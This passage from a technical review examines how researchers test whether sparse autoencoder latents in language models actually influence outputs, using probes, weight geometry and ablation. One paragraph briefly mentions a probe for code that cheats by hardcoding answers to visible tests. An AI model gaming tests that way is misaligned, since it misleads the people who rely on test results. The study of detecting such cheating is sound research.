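Ablating the 16 latents closest to the probe flipped about 6% of answers, and ablating the 16 shared latents flipped about twice as many. The size of the edit doesn't explain this difference, because the shared latents accounted for less of the activation's length (5.7%, compared with 13.9% for the latents closest to the probe). The gap narrowed when the team ranked latents on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. Shared latents then flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only latents 8.5%, so the probe-only latents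 do have some effect.

The shared latents seem to push the model towards saying "True", whether or not the statement is true. In a run on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way. The model had originally said "True" 710 times, so 12% of its "True" answers and 4% of its "False" answers changed. The share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. The latents do affect the output, but "truth" would be a poor label for them.

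When Tiwari and colleagues used the gradient ranking alone, it did no better than the probe ranking, and its top 16 latents flipped only 5.4% of answers. This need not conflict with Guo and colleagues' result, because the two teams calculated different things. Attribution for a zero-ablation includes the latent's activation, but Tiwari and colleagues' ranking leaves it out, so a latent that never fires on these prompts can still rank high. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that latents near the top of both rankings work better because they are active as well as aligned with the probe. This explanation is uncertain because neither ranking measures activation.

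Sometimes the latents miss most of the information that a probe uses. Tiwari and colleagues also tried a probe in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B for code that cheats by hardcoding the answers to visible tests. Only 26% of the probe's signal was in the SAE's reconstruction, and the rest was in the error term. Ablating the latents most aligned with the probe changed about a third of its predictions on the reconstruction, but almost none on the original activations. The team therefore did not test whether these latents affected the model's behaviour.

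### Reasoning or vocabulary

Observing activations can also mislead researchers about what makes a latent fire. Several teams have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with those on other text. The two kinds of text differ in vocabulary as well as in reasoning, so a latent that detects "wait" or "let's" would pass this test.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that SAE training makes this outcome likely. In their simplified model, reasoning text produces a fixed cue, such as a recurring word, along one direction, plus a component that varies with the wording of the reasoning and spreads over many directions. A common penalty on total activation in effect subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each contribution and drops any smaller than that amount. Suppose the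 amount is 1, the cue contributes 3, and the varying component also has length 3 but spreads over 100 directions, about 0.3 in each. The cue survives with an activation of 2, and almost all of the varying component disappears. The model assumes the dictionary already contains all the right directions and leaves out how an SAE learns them, so it gives a reason to expect the problem but does not prove that it occurs.

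Ma and colleagues compared two sets of reasoning texts, one on hard mathematics problems and one on general questions, with ordinary web text. For each of 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they took the 100 latents whose activation differed most between the reasoning text and the web text, relative to its spread. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each latent into 64-token passages of web text, often adding just three words at the start.

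Between 45% and 90% of the latents responded, meaning that their average activation rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is a low threshold. Between 23% and 66% passed a stricter threshold of 0.8, but in the older Gemma 2 models only 1 to 8% of the selected latents did.

A test that inserts only a few words could miss latents that respond to a longer phrase or a style of writing. For 248 of the latents that had not responded, the team asked another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what each latent detects and write two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that made the latent fire at more than half its maximum activation on reasoning text. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning passage that kept the meaning but held the latent below 5% of that maximum. After seeing the results, Gemini 3 Pro classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning latent.

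One latent, for instance, fired on a passage that began by examining the numbers in a problem about a girl who gives away 4 of her 7 stickers. It did not fire on a version that explained the same subtraction without "I" or "first", but it fired on a description of someone who "first comprehensively" stocked a break room and "next" organised the power cables.

This is good evidence against the label "reasoning" for the latents tested, but weaker evidence that SAEs contain no latents for reasoning. Ma and colleagues required a single latent to track reasoning through every rewording, and they acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many latents, or that one latent could respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning. They also did not run the counterexample test on latents with well-established labels, so we do not know how many of those labels would hold up when a language model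 searches for counterexamples.

These tests measured only when latents fire. To look for effects, Ma and colleagues steered with three of their latents, at twice each latent's maximum activation on reasoning text. One cut the model's score on difficult science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%, while another lowered it only to 33.3%. None improved the score on those questions or on a mathematics competition. The largest drop, 24 percentage points, is a large effect, although the paper describes the results as minimal changes or declines. Without a random control, however, the drop could be damage that any edit of that size would do.

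### What observational scores are good for

If the aim is only to detect something, it does not matter whether the model uses the latents involved. Tiwari and colleagues' truth probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly, and the ablation results do not make it a worse detector.

Observation can also produce a useful shortlist, depending on the score. Guo and colleagues used several scores to choose up to ten latents per task, then zero-ablated each set on held-out prompts. Ablating the sets chosen by probe coefficient hardly changed the answer's log-probability. Sets chosen by attribution had a larger effect than those chosen by coefficient, correlation or a rank test in all 28 combinations of model and task. They had a larger effect than sets chosen by a simple difference between group averages in only 24 combinations, and than FDFI sets in 23. The FDFI sets had the larger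 average effect in Gemma-2-2B, and attribution's advantage over FDFI across all the models was not statistically reliable. The comparison also favours attribution, because it selects latents for the largest estimated ablation effect.

The best set of latents in Tiwari and colleagues' comparison also came from an observational score. They trained a filter to reproduce the probe's output from as few latents as possible, taking into account how strongly each latent fired. Ablating the filter's top 16 latents flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole probe direction, which flipped 18.1%. The filter used no information about the model's answers. It probably worked because the probe direction affects the answer and the filter selected the latents that contribute most to the activation along that direction. The filter's training could not have shown that the direction affects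 the answer; the team learned that only by removing the direction.

Selective firing and influence are sometimes correlated. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) examines latents that respond to spatial content such as compass directions. The more selective latents also contributed more to the model's answers to spatial questions, according to a gradient estimate. But the same study found that languages had far fewer latents in common when it ranked latents by estimated contribution than when it ranked them by how often they fired. Firing patterns alone would have made the model's processing look more similar across languages than the gradients suggest it is.

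## What encoder and decoder directions reveal without running the model

A latent's encoder and decoder directions stay fixed once SAE training ends, so researchers can study them without choosing any prompts. Comparing two directions therefore avoids one problem with comparing activation patterns, which can be distorted by a word that happens to recur in the prompts. It also takes little enough compute to cover every latent in a dictionary.

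### Why a latent has two directions

Neuroscientists who decode brain recordings had already made the same distinction. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) takes it from a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues and applies it to model activations. A filter is the direction that gives the clearest reading of a concept, and a pattern is the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes. An SAE's encoder direction works like a filter, and its decoder direction works like a pattern.

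Latents A and B from the earlier example have decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If a text contains A's concept at strength 2 and B's at strength 1, with no error term, the activation is (2.6, 0.8). Using A's decoder direction as its encoder direction would give a dot product of 2.6, because B's concept adds 0.6. The encoder direction (1, −0.75) gives exactly 2, because its dot product is 1 with A's decoder direction and 0 with B's. The −0.75 only cancels B's contribution, so someone who read the encoder direction as a description of A's concept would wrongly conclude that the concept lowers the activation's second number.

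Haufe and colleagues also showed how to get from a filter w to a pattern a. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* gives the formula:

a = Σ w

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the activation vary together. If the strengths of A and B vary independently with variance 1, the rows of Σ are (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Multiplying Σ by (1, −0.75) gives (1, 0), which is A's decoder direction.

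The choice of direction matters for interventions. Adding A's decoder direction to (2.6, 0.8) raises A's concept from 2 to 3 and leaves B's at 1. Adding the encoder direction instead gives (3.6, 0.05), which puts A at 3.56 and B at 0.06, so the edit almost erases B's concept. *Shaping & Monitoring Models* provides some evidence that the choice also matters in practice. On Waterbirds, a set of bird images with misleading backgrounds, results improved steadily as the direction moved from a probe (a filter) towards the difference between group averages (a pattern). However, the experiment did not compare the encoder and decoder directions of an SAE latent.

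### What a low cosine indicates

The cosine between two directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For latent A, the cosine between the encoder and decoder directions is 0.8. Some SAEs have tied weights, which force each latent's encoder and decoder directions to be the same, but most do not.

Bricken and colleagues used untied weights and found that latents with similar decoder directions had encoder directions offset in ways that reduced crosstalk. In a comment published with their paper, Neel Nanda reported a median cosine of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions in his replication, and gave much the same explanation. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) found an average cosine of about 0.8 in most layers of Gemma-2-9B, about 0.55 in its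 early layers, and lower values throughout Llama-3.1-8B. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found an average of 0.57. Latents with close neighbours tended to have lower cosines, as we would expect if the encoder has to cancel interference from similar latents.

A low cosine can also come from feature absorption, in which a latent for a broad concept stops firing wherever a more specific latent fires. Suppose "animal" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "dog" adds a further (0, 1), so a text about dogs gives (1, 1). The SAE could fire one latent for each part, but its total activation is lower if the dog latent has the decoder direction (1, 1) and the animal latent has the encoder direction (1, −1). The animal latent then fires on cats but not on dogs, and the reconstruction is still perfect.

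The animal latent's cosine is 0.71, and its encoder subtracts a correlated direction just as A's does. The cosine alone can't show whether a latent has cancelled interference or misses part of its concept. A comment on the post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* suggests finding the texts that score highest along each direction and looking for discrepancies. If dog texts score high along the decoder direction but don't activate the latent, absorption is a likely explanation, but this check requires running the model. The post reports that tying the encoder and decoder weights solves absorption in toy models, but a tied latent can't cancel crosstalk such as the extra 0.6 in A's reading.

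When the cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder directions is close to zero, the latent may have failed to train. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, discarded latents below 0.1 for this reason. When they added a penalty on large weights while training an SAE on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, only 1,699 latents passed the threshold, compared with 16,384 without the penalty. A language model that judged the outputs rated steering successful in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without it.

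This doesn't show that latents with high cosines steer better. Jedryszek and Crook attribute the gain mainly to the removal of weak or redundant latents. They also steered only with latents that had received a valid description. All 300 latents sampled from the ordinary SAE had one, but only 185 of the 300 from the penalised SAE did.

### A matching decoder direction on a silent latent

Researchers often say that an SAE has "recovered" a concept if one of its decoder directions lies close to the concept's direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested whether such a latent also fires for the concept. The test requires knowing the true directions, so Bal trained a toy model to compress 32 artificial features into 8 numbers. The model represented 22 of them well and dropped the rest. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed activations and matched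 each of the 22 features to the latent whose decoder direction had the highest absolute cosine with the feature's direction.

Bal called a matched latent causally inert if it never fired on 500 inputs in which only its feature was present, because ablating it there would change nothing. In a deliberately weak SAE, which let 13 latents fire at once, 17 of the 22 matched latents were inert. One of the inert latents had a cosine of 0.92, above the study's threshold of 0.90 for counting a feature as recovered.

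The other 16 were below the threshold, so a researcher applying that threshold would not have counted them as recovered. According to the paper's abstract, inert latents make up 77% of the features that passed, but 77% is 17 out of all 22 matches.

In a better SAE, which let only four latents fire at once, all 22 features passed the threshold, but two of the matched latents were inert despite cosines above 0.999. When Bal retrained the SAEs, the better one again had two such latents, and this time Bal traced the cause. The toy model had stored some features as opposites, like (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the SAE had learned one latent for each such pair. If we ignore the sign of the cosine, the latent matches both features almost perfectly, but it fires only for the one with a positive cosine. Keeping the sign would have exposed the problem.

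An "inert" latent can still affect a feature that it doesn't detect. When Bal forced one of these latents to a negative value, the feature it never fired for rose in the output by 310 times the average movement of the other features.

None of these figures is an estimate for production SAEs. The toy model has only 22 usable features, which Bal presented one at a time, and the SAE with 17 inert latents was weak by design. Its count was also unstable. After retraining, 18 of the 22 features passed the threshold in the weak SAE, but only 3 of them had inert latents. Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, estimating each concept's direction from 16 prompts. Seven passed a looser threshold of 0.5, and one of them had a latent that never fired. Seven concepts are too few to estimate a rate, and the estimated directions may be wrong.

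### Projecting a decoder direction onto the vocabulary

The decoder direction also gives a prediction about the model's output. In its last step, a transformer normalises the residual stream vector and takes its dot product with one stored vector per token, which gives that token's logit. These stored vectors form the unembedding matrix, W_U. The logit lens applies this last step to a vector from an earlier layer. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), which uses the method to help choose latents for steering, credits Bloom and Lin with suggesting it for decoder directions in 2024. For a decoder direction d, the scores are:

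ℓ = W_Uᵀ LN(d)

LN stands for the normalisation. Suppose the stored vector is (2, 0) for "hot" and (−1, 1) for "cold". If we leave out normalisation, A's decoder direction (1, 0) scores 2 for "hot" and −1 for "cold". Each unit of A's activation should then raise the logit of "hot" by 2 and lower that of "cold" by 1, as long as later layers don't respond to it.

Liu and Deng applied this to every latent in SAEs for three models. They classed a latent as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the latents in the two Gemma 2 models passed, with more in the first and last layers than in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, more than half passed in the last layer but almost none in the early layers, where many encoder directions instead lined up with the embeddings of input tokens.

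They then checked the predictions by ablation. In each of 16 layers across Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they took up to 100 semantic latents, zero-ablated each one on the text where it fired most strongly, and measured the change in the logit of its top-scoring token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer. For control latents that fired at the same position, it was at most 0.13.

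The effects on the predicted tokens are large, but the controls exaggerate the contrast. Liu and Deng matched each control to its semantic latent on the length of the decoder direction, not on activation. The semantic latent was at its peak activation, while the control only had to be active, so removing the control may have been a much smaller edit. The measured token was also the semantic latent's top token, and there was no particular reason to expect an unrelated latent to affect it. Because they reported only the size of each change, the figures don't show whether the logit moved in the predicted direction.

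### What later layers do with the direction

The logit lens is a reasonable guide to a component's direct effect. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared it with patching only the direct path from individual neurons to the output, and the results differed mainly in magnitude. But these neurons were in a late layer, whereas most SAE latents have many layers after them.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes the logit lens as setting the contributions of all later layers to zero, and reports that it consistently gives some tokens more probability than the model's final output does. Suppose a later layer adds (−1.5, 0) in response to each unit along A's direction. The net change is then (−0.5, 0), which lowers the logit of "hot" by 1, although the logit lens predicted a rise of 2.

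The opposite error is also possible, because information the model relies on later may not show up as a top-ranked token (*PatchLens*, 2026). For example, a latent may affect which positions the next layer's attention heads attend to. Liu and Deng searched for such latents by multiplying decoder directions by the heads' weights. For 54% of latents in Gemma-2-9B, at least one head gave over 95% of its simulated attention to just ten other latents. The same was true of only 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. The simulation is artificial because every latent in the dictionary competes for attention at once, whereas only a small fraction are active on real text.

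Ablation supported these predictions too. In 93 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing one of these latents changed the predicted head's attention more than removing its control did. The controls had the same weakness as before, and the test measured attention, not the model's output. But it shows that a latent with a meaningless list of top tokens may still affect what the model does next.

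### Forecasting side effects from geometry

Weights can also help predict the side effects of an intervention. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 latents in each of four models by adding the latent's decoder direction once, at the last token. Duan measured how consistently each edit changed the logits across texts and how many latents in a later layer it disturbed. Predictions based only on the geometry of the SAE's weights had rank correlations of 0.29 to 0.52 with consistency and 0.09 to 0.54 with the number of disturbed latents, depending on the model.

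In GPT-2 small, the best single predictor of side effects was how close a latent's decoder direction lay to its nearest neighbours. Steering a latent with close neighbours disturbed more of the later latents, probably because adding its direction also adds part of theirs. In the other three models, different properties predicted side effects best. Duan's forecasts came from a regression fitted to latents whose effects had already been measured, so anyone using the method on a new SAE would have to steer some of its latents first. Like Jedryszek and Crook, Duan steered only along decoder directions, so neither study shows how much worse encoder directions would do.

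The weights are enough to answer some questions, such as whether two latents would make nearly the same change to the residual stream. For an SAE on the last layer, they also nearly determine a latent's effect on the logits, apart from normalisation. But they do not show how often or how strongly a latent fires on real text, or what else is active when it does. A latent whose decoder direction strongly raises the logit for "hot" makes little difference to the model's predictions if it almost never fires where "hot" could be the next word.

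## Removing latents and measuring the change in output

A latent's decoder direction predicts how the latent would change the output if it fired. Ablating the latent on ordinary text measures the change it causes when it fires at its usual strength, alongside the latents that usually fire with it.

### How widely one latent's effect spreads

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used ablation to measure how many output tokens each latent affects. They hypothesized that natural features affect few output tokens, just as they are active on few input tokens. They trained TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest latents at each token and set the rest to zero, on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 8. Then they ablated the active latents one at a time and recorded the change in every logit at 16 token positions, none earlier than the edited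 one. At each position they subtracted the median change, because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities.

For a list of n changes x₁ to xₙ, the effective share of affected logits is:

share = (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)² / (n · (x₁² + … + xₙ²))

The share is 16/64, or 25%, if an ablation changes one logit out of four by 4 and leaves the others alone, and 16/16, or 100%, if it changes all four by 1. Random numbers with a bell-shaped distribution give 2/π, or about 64%. Removing single entries of the residual stream gave 60%, close to the value for random numbers, while removing latents gave 10 to 14%.

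Latents therefore have much more concentrated effects than the raw entries do. But GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so even 10% is equivalent to 5,000 tokens at each position. The measure also doesn't depend on which tokens changed or on the size of the effect, since doubling every change gives the same share. A latent for Arabic script could score well even if removing it changed only the predictions for French words. In a toy model with known features, Bal compared an ablation's effect on the matching feature with its effect on everything else. A ratio near 1 between the two effects indicates general damage.

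As k increased, the effects in GPT-2 small became more concentrated, but the trend reversed at k = 512. The model's residual stream has only 768 dimensions, and an SAE with almost as many active latents as dimensions can reconstruct activations well without finding meaningful parts. Many of its latents also fire on a large share of tokens.

### Latents for a single token

For most latents, it is hard to predict which logit an ablation should change. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, avoided this problem by studying latents that correspond to one token, such as "Manhattan". They ablated only latents whose decoder direction was close to one token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input, and clearly further from every other token's. They set each latent to zero wherever it fired in 4,096 passages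 of web text and averaged the change in that token's logit. The experiments covered 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE.

Cho and colleagues compared each latent with five random control latents from the same SAE, whose average activations were within a factor of two of its own. They ablated the controls at the same positions and measured the effect on the same token's logit. In 178 of the 208 layers, ablating the single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more than ablating the controls, after a correction for the number of tests. Of the other 30 layers, 24 were in Gemma-3-1B, one of the smallest models in the study.

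Most of these effects were small. The median drop was between 0.002 and 0.03 in six of the seven combinations and 0.37 in the other, which used Llama-3.1-8B. A drop of 0.003 lowers a token's odds by 0.3%. Even a small drop is significant because the controls had almost no effect, but a control that was silent at the chosen positions could not have had one. The effect also depended on the kind of token. Among latents for numbers, 58% changed the logit by more than 0.1, compared with 13% of latents for ordinary nouns, which made up about half of the sample.

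Cho and colleagues also tested whether the drop occurred merely because the chosen latents point towards the token. Their second control removed the other latents whose decoder directions were closest to the token's embedding. Removing the single-token latents did significantly more damage in eight of nine layers, but close matches were scarce. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, removing the nearest available controls lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token latents, so direction alone may explain much of the effect there.

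If a latent fires on "Manhattan", the model has just read that word and now has to predict the next one, which is rarely "Manhattan" again. If removing the latent lowers the logit for "Manhattan", that is evidence that the latent affects the output, but it doesn't show that the latent helped the model predict the text.

### Early and late layers

In the Gemma models, latents in later layers had larger effects on the logit. With GemmaScope, a set of public SAEs from Google DeepMind, the average drop in Gemma-2-2B was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last. With BatchTopK, another family of SAEs, the corresponding drops were 0.006 and 0.182.

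Cho and colleagues also applied the logit lens at each later layer to measure how much an ablation disrupted the model's intermediate predictions. This disruption showed the opposite pattern across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, ablations in early layers caused about 7 times as much total disruption as those in late layers with GemmaScope, and 16 times as much with BatchTopK. A late latent adds its direction to the residual stream shortly before the model computes the logits, so removing it changes the logits almost directly. An early latent passes through many layers that can use, transform or replace its contribution. However, part of the difference arises because the total for an early latent includes disruption from more layers.

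The pattern for logits does not hold in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average drop was largest at layer 1, at 1.83, and was only 0.11 at layer 30, the second-to-last layer.

### Tokens that keep their rank

The Llama-3.1-8B results also show how much depends on the choice of output measure. Cho and colleagues used the logit lens to rank all tokens at the edited layer before and after each ablation. They counted a token as recovered if its rank number had no more than doubled, with some leeway for tokens near the top. This happened for 96 to 98% of latents with LlamaScope, a family of public SAEs for Llama models, and for 62 to 71% with GemmaScope on the two Gemma-2 models.

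"Recovery" is a slightly misleading name, because the test measures the token's rank at the edited layer, before any later layer can compensate. A token keeps its rank because the rest of the activation (the other latents and the error term) still points towards it. Cho and colleagues describe LlamaScope latents as locally redundant for this reason. Yet ablating these latents in Llama-3.1-8B produced by far the largest median drop in the final logit. A high recovery rate therefore doesn't mean that the latent is unnecessary, because a token can lose much of its score and still keep its rank if it started well ahead of the other tokens.

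It is unclear why LlamaScope differs. One possible reason is the activation function f, which determines which latents stay active. In GemmaScope, each latent is active whenever it exceeds its own threshold, while TopK and BatchTopK keep only a limited number of the strongest latents. Cho and colleagues matched 627 pairs of BatchTopK and GemmaScope latents for the same token in Gemma models. Removing the BatchTopK latent lowered the token's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for the GemmaScope latent. But when they compared SAEs of equal size that differed mainly in the activation function, the threshold type had the larger effect, at 311 places compared with 200 for TopK.

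They concluded that the activation function alone can't explain the difference, so other parts of the training recipe, such as the length of the decoder directions, may be responsible. The language model is another possible cause, because they tested LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B and the other SAE families only on other models. But the choice of SAE matters even within one model. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the latent for "al", as in "et al.", lowered that token's logit by 0.38 with GemmaScope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK.

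### Latents that predict wrong answers

Single-token latents are easier to test because their labels specify which output to measure. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) instead studied latents whose activations predicted whether a model would answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. They used two Gemma 3 chat models and eight sets of questions. Before intervening, they discarded latents that mainly tracked the answer letter, prompt format, option order or topic. They then kept only the 55 remaining latents whose decoder directions strongly affected the difference between the right and wrong answers' logits.

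They edited one latent at a time in five ways: zero-ablation, mean-ablation and three strengths of upward steering. They measured the effect on the margin, which is the logit of the right letter minus the highest logit among the wrong letters. As controls, they made the same edits to randomly chosen latents that were active at the same positions. The table pools all five edits, so it does not show the effect of ablation alone.

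| Where the edit applied | Outcome | Selected latents | Random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer options | Average size of change in margin | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Question and answer options | Wrong answers corrected | 0.189% | 0.058% |
| Final token of the prompt | Average size of change in margin | 0.154 | 0.237 |

Within the question and options, the selected latents did better than random ones, but almost none of the edits changed an answer. Of 41,280 edits, 35 turned a wrong answer into a right one and 36 did the reverse. The 35 corrections came from 14 combinations of latent and prompt, each counted up to five times. The average change in margin was also close to zero, because edits helped about as often as they hurt. These latents somewhat influence the choice between answers, but these results give no evidence that they cause the errors they predict.

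Even the advantage in margin is uncertain, because Nourbakhsh and colleagues did not match the random latents exactly on firing rate or edit size. After they adjusted for edit size and other differences, the advantage remained for edits to the options, but not for edits to the question or for the two together.

The filter may explain why the selected latents did worse at the final token. The model is about to write an answer letter there, so the latents that track answer letters, which the filter removes, probably have the most influence on the margin. A rival selection method without this filter changed the margin by 1.76 on average at that token, but it did not correct significantly more answers than either the selected or the random latents. About 95% of the latents it used failed the filter in every setting where it had chosen them.

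### Selective latents with partial effects

A latent can also be strongly selective and still account for only a small part of an answer. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) returned to the name-completion task in GPT-2 small and trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the last token of such prompts, at layer 9. For each of 16 names, at least one latent fired strongly when that name was the right answer and weakly when it was the wrong one. Ablating one of the ten most selective latents lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67, from 3.77, when its name was the answer, and hardly changed it otherwise. This cuts the odds in favour of the right name from about 43 to 1 to about 22 to 1, which is too small a drop to change the answer on a typical prompt.

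Munigety then ablated up to fifteen selective latents together. Accuracy fell from 100% to 98.4% with the first latent and stayed there, while the average logit difference fell from 3.71 to 3.33. Munigety concluded that the model has redundant pathways for this task. Earlier work had found backup attention heads, so this is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of it. The ten most selective latents corresponded to ten different names, so on a typical prompt the joint ablation probably removed only one or two latents for the right answer. A stronger test would remove every latent that carries information about "Mary" and then measure the model's accuracy on sentences whose correct completion is "Mary".

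Among the top ten latents, the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. The latent for "Sid" fired 322 times as strongly when Sid was the right answer as when he was the wrong one, but removing it lowered the logit difference by only 0.34. The latent for "Jane" had a ratio of 19 and an effect of 1.16. A ratio can be large because the latent barely fires in the comparison condition, which has no obvious connection with its effect on the output.

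This is weak evidence for a general rule that selective latents matter less. With ten latents, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The measurements are also unstable. In a later experiment with the original wording, removing the "Sid" latent lowered the logit difference by 0.85 instead of 0.34. The data do support the weaker claim that researchers can't use selectivity to rank latents by importance.

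The average effect of removing a latent also fell, from 0.89 to 0.42, when Munigety reworded the prompts from "John gave a drink to" to phrases like "it was John who handed a drink to". The latents fired almost as strongly as before, and the model still solved the task, so it must have relied more on something else.

### When the labelled latent is silent

In cases of feature absorption, such as the animal and dog latents earlier, it is unclear which latent the model relies on. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used ablation to find out in *A is for Absorption*. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", preceded by a few worked examples, and applied an SAE at the word to be spelled. They measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25.

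At layer 3, latent 6510 appeared to detect words that start with S. It fired on most such words but not on "short", although a probe could read the first letter of "short" from the activation and the model could name it. Latent 1085 fired on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". Ablating latent 1085 on the word "short" changed the model's answer far more than ablating any other latent.

Latent 1085 might have mattered because it carried information about the word other than its first letter. To check this, Chanin and colleagues compared its decoder direction with the direction of the probe for S. The cosine was 0.12, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fired on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other words, so the two latents add about the same amount along the probe direction. The team then removed the probe direction from latent 1085's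 decoder direction and repeated the ablation, so that the ablation left the S component in place. It no longer had an effect, which is good evidence that the model named the letter using the part of latent 1085 that encodes "starts with S".

Zero-ablating latent 6510 on "short" changes nothing, because its activation is already zero. Someone who tested only that latent because it had the right label would wrongly conclude that the model spells "short" without using a representation of the letter S. Latent 1085 would also be easy to overlook, because its label gives no reason to connect it with spelling. Chanin and colleagues avoided both mistakes by ranking all the active latents according to their effect on a given prompt. The ablation evidence comes from one word, but the team found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones.

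### Large effects from broken cancellation

Massive activations can make ranking latents by ablation effect less reliable. These are extremely large values that many transformers produce in a few entries of the residual stream at certain tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that they can place up to 99.9% of the variance in a model's activations along a single direction. An SAE must reconstruct that direction accurately to achieve a low error, and it can do so with several latents that each point only partly along it.

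Suppose the activation is (6, 0), with the massive value in the first entry. Two latents with decoder directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can rebuild it if each has an activation of 5, since they contribute (3, 4) and (3, −4) and the second entries cancel. Zero-ablating only the first latent leaves (3, −4), and the damage may come mostly from the −4, which the edit introduced into an entry that was zero. Keeping the error term doesn't help, because the edit subtracts the same vector either way. Ablating both latents leaves (0, 0), which has no error in the second entry.

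This seems to happen in real models. Delisle and Tan took the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects in each SAE and split each latent's contribution into a part along the dominant direction and a part perpendicular to it. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, removing only the perpendicular part, which left the dominant direction intact, reproduced 88 to 100% of the total increase in loss.

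Most of the GPT-2 latents involved were also specific to one training run. About 47 of the top 50 had no close counterpart when Delisle and Tan retrained the SAE from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. In the two Gemma-2 models, where the dominant direction holds less of the variance, about 90% of the top latents recurred.

For an existing SAE, Delisle and Tan recommend excluding any latent whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more. This excluded only 1 to 4% of latents, but in GPT-2 it cut the average effect of the top 50, measured as the increase in loss, from 0.097 to 0.013. Excluding them also raised the success rate from 0% to 32% when the team patched latents chosen from the top 50 to switch Pythia-1.4B's verb between "is" and "are".

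A large ablation effect is therefore weak evidence of use if the latent partly overlaps with a massive activation. The size of the problem depends on how the SAE was trained. An explicit penalty on the total activation of latents discourages cancelling pairs, and the top latents of SAEs trained with this penalty recurred 95 to 100% of the time. Delisle and Tan also found that the dominant direction barely distorted the reconstruction scores of GemmaScope, LlamaScope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, so ablation rankings from those dictionaries may be more reliable.

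### When an ablation has no effect

Ablation can also make an important latent look irrelevant. Suppose a model gives the right answer as long as at least one of two latents is active, and both are active on the prompt. Removing either one alone has no effect, so the two single effects sum to zero, but removing both makes the answer wrong. Self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the edit, can also hide an effect, but this example doesn't require it.

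SAE training can create such redundancy by splitting one concept across several latents. Cho and colleagues varied the number of latents that could be active at once in TopK SAEs for layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B. Removing a single-token latent lowered its token's logit by an average of 0.152 with 25 active latents, but by only 0.036 with 100. The language model was the same, so the smaller effect can't mean that it relied less on the token. More latents probably represented the token, so removing one had less effect. SAEs with a separate threshold for each latent showed no such trend, so this explanation may apply only to SAEs that limit how many latents can be active at once.

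*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that chat models adopt, reports that ablating a single latent rarely changed a behaviour already known to involve it. This check was only preliminary, but it led the researchers to steer with their latents instead, because redundancy can hide the effect of removing a latent but does not hide the effect of an added signal. However, steering tests whether adding a latent can change the output, not whether the model normally uses that latent.

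Removing a whole group of latents tests redundancy more directly. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) applied this test to tasks that a model has to learn from examples in its prompt. On one task, ablating nine selected latents together at the final token cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating random groups of nine latents that fired about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average. The drop ranged from 4 to 82 percentage points across tasks and SAEs. A large drop shows that the model needs something in the group, but not that it needs each latent.

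If removing such a group also has no effect, it is more likely that the model does not use these latents. This is still hard to establish, because the group may be missing an overlooked latent, such as the one for "short" in the spelling task, and the error term may contain another copy of the information.

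## Whether a latent has the same effect across prompts and retrained dictionaries

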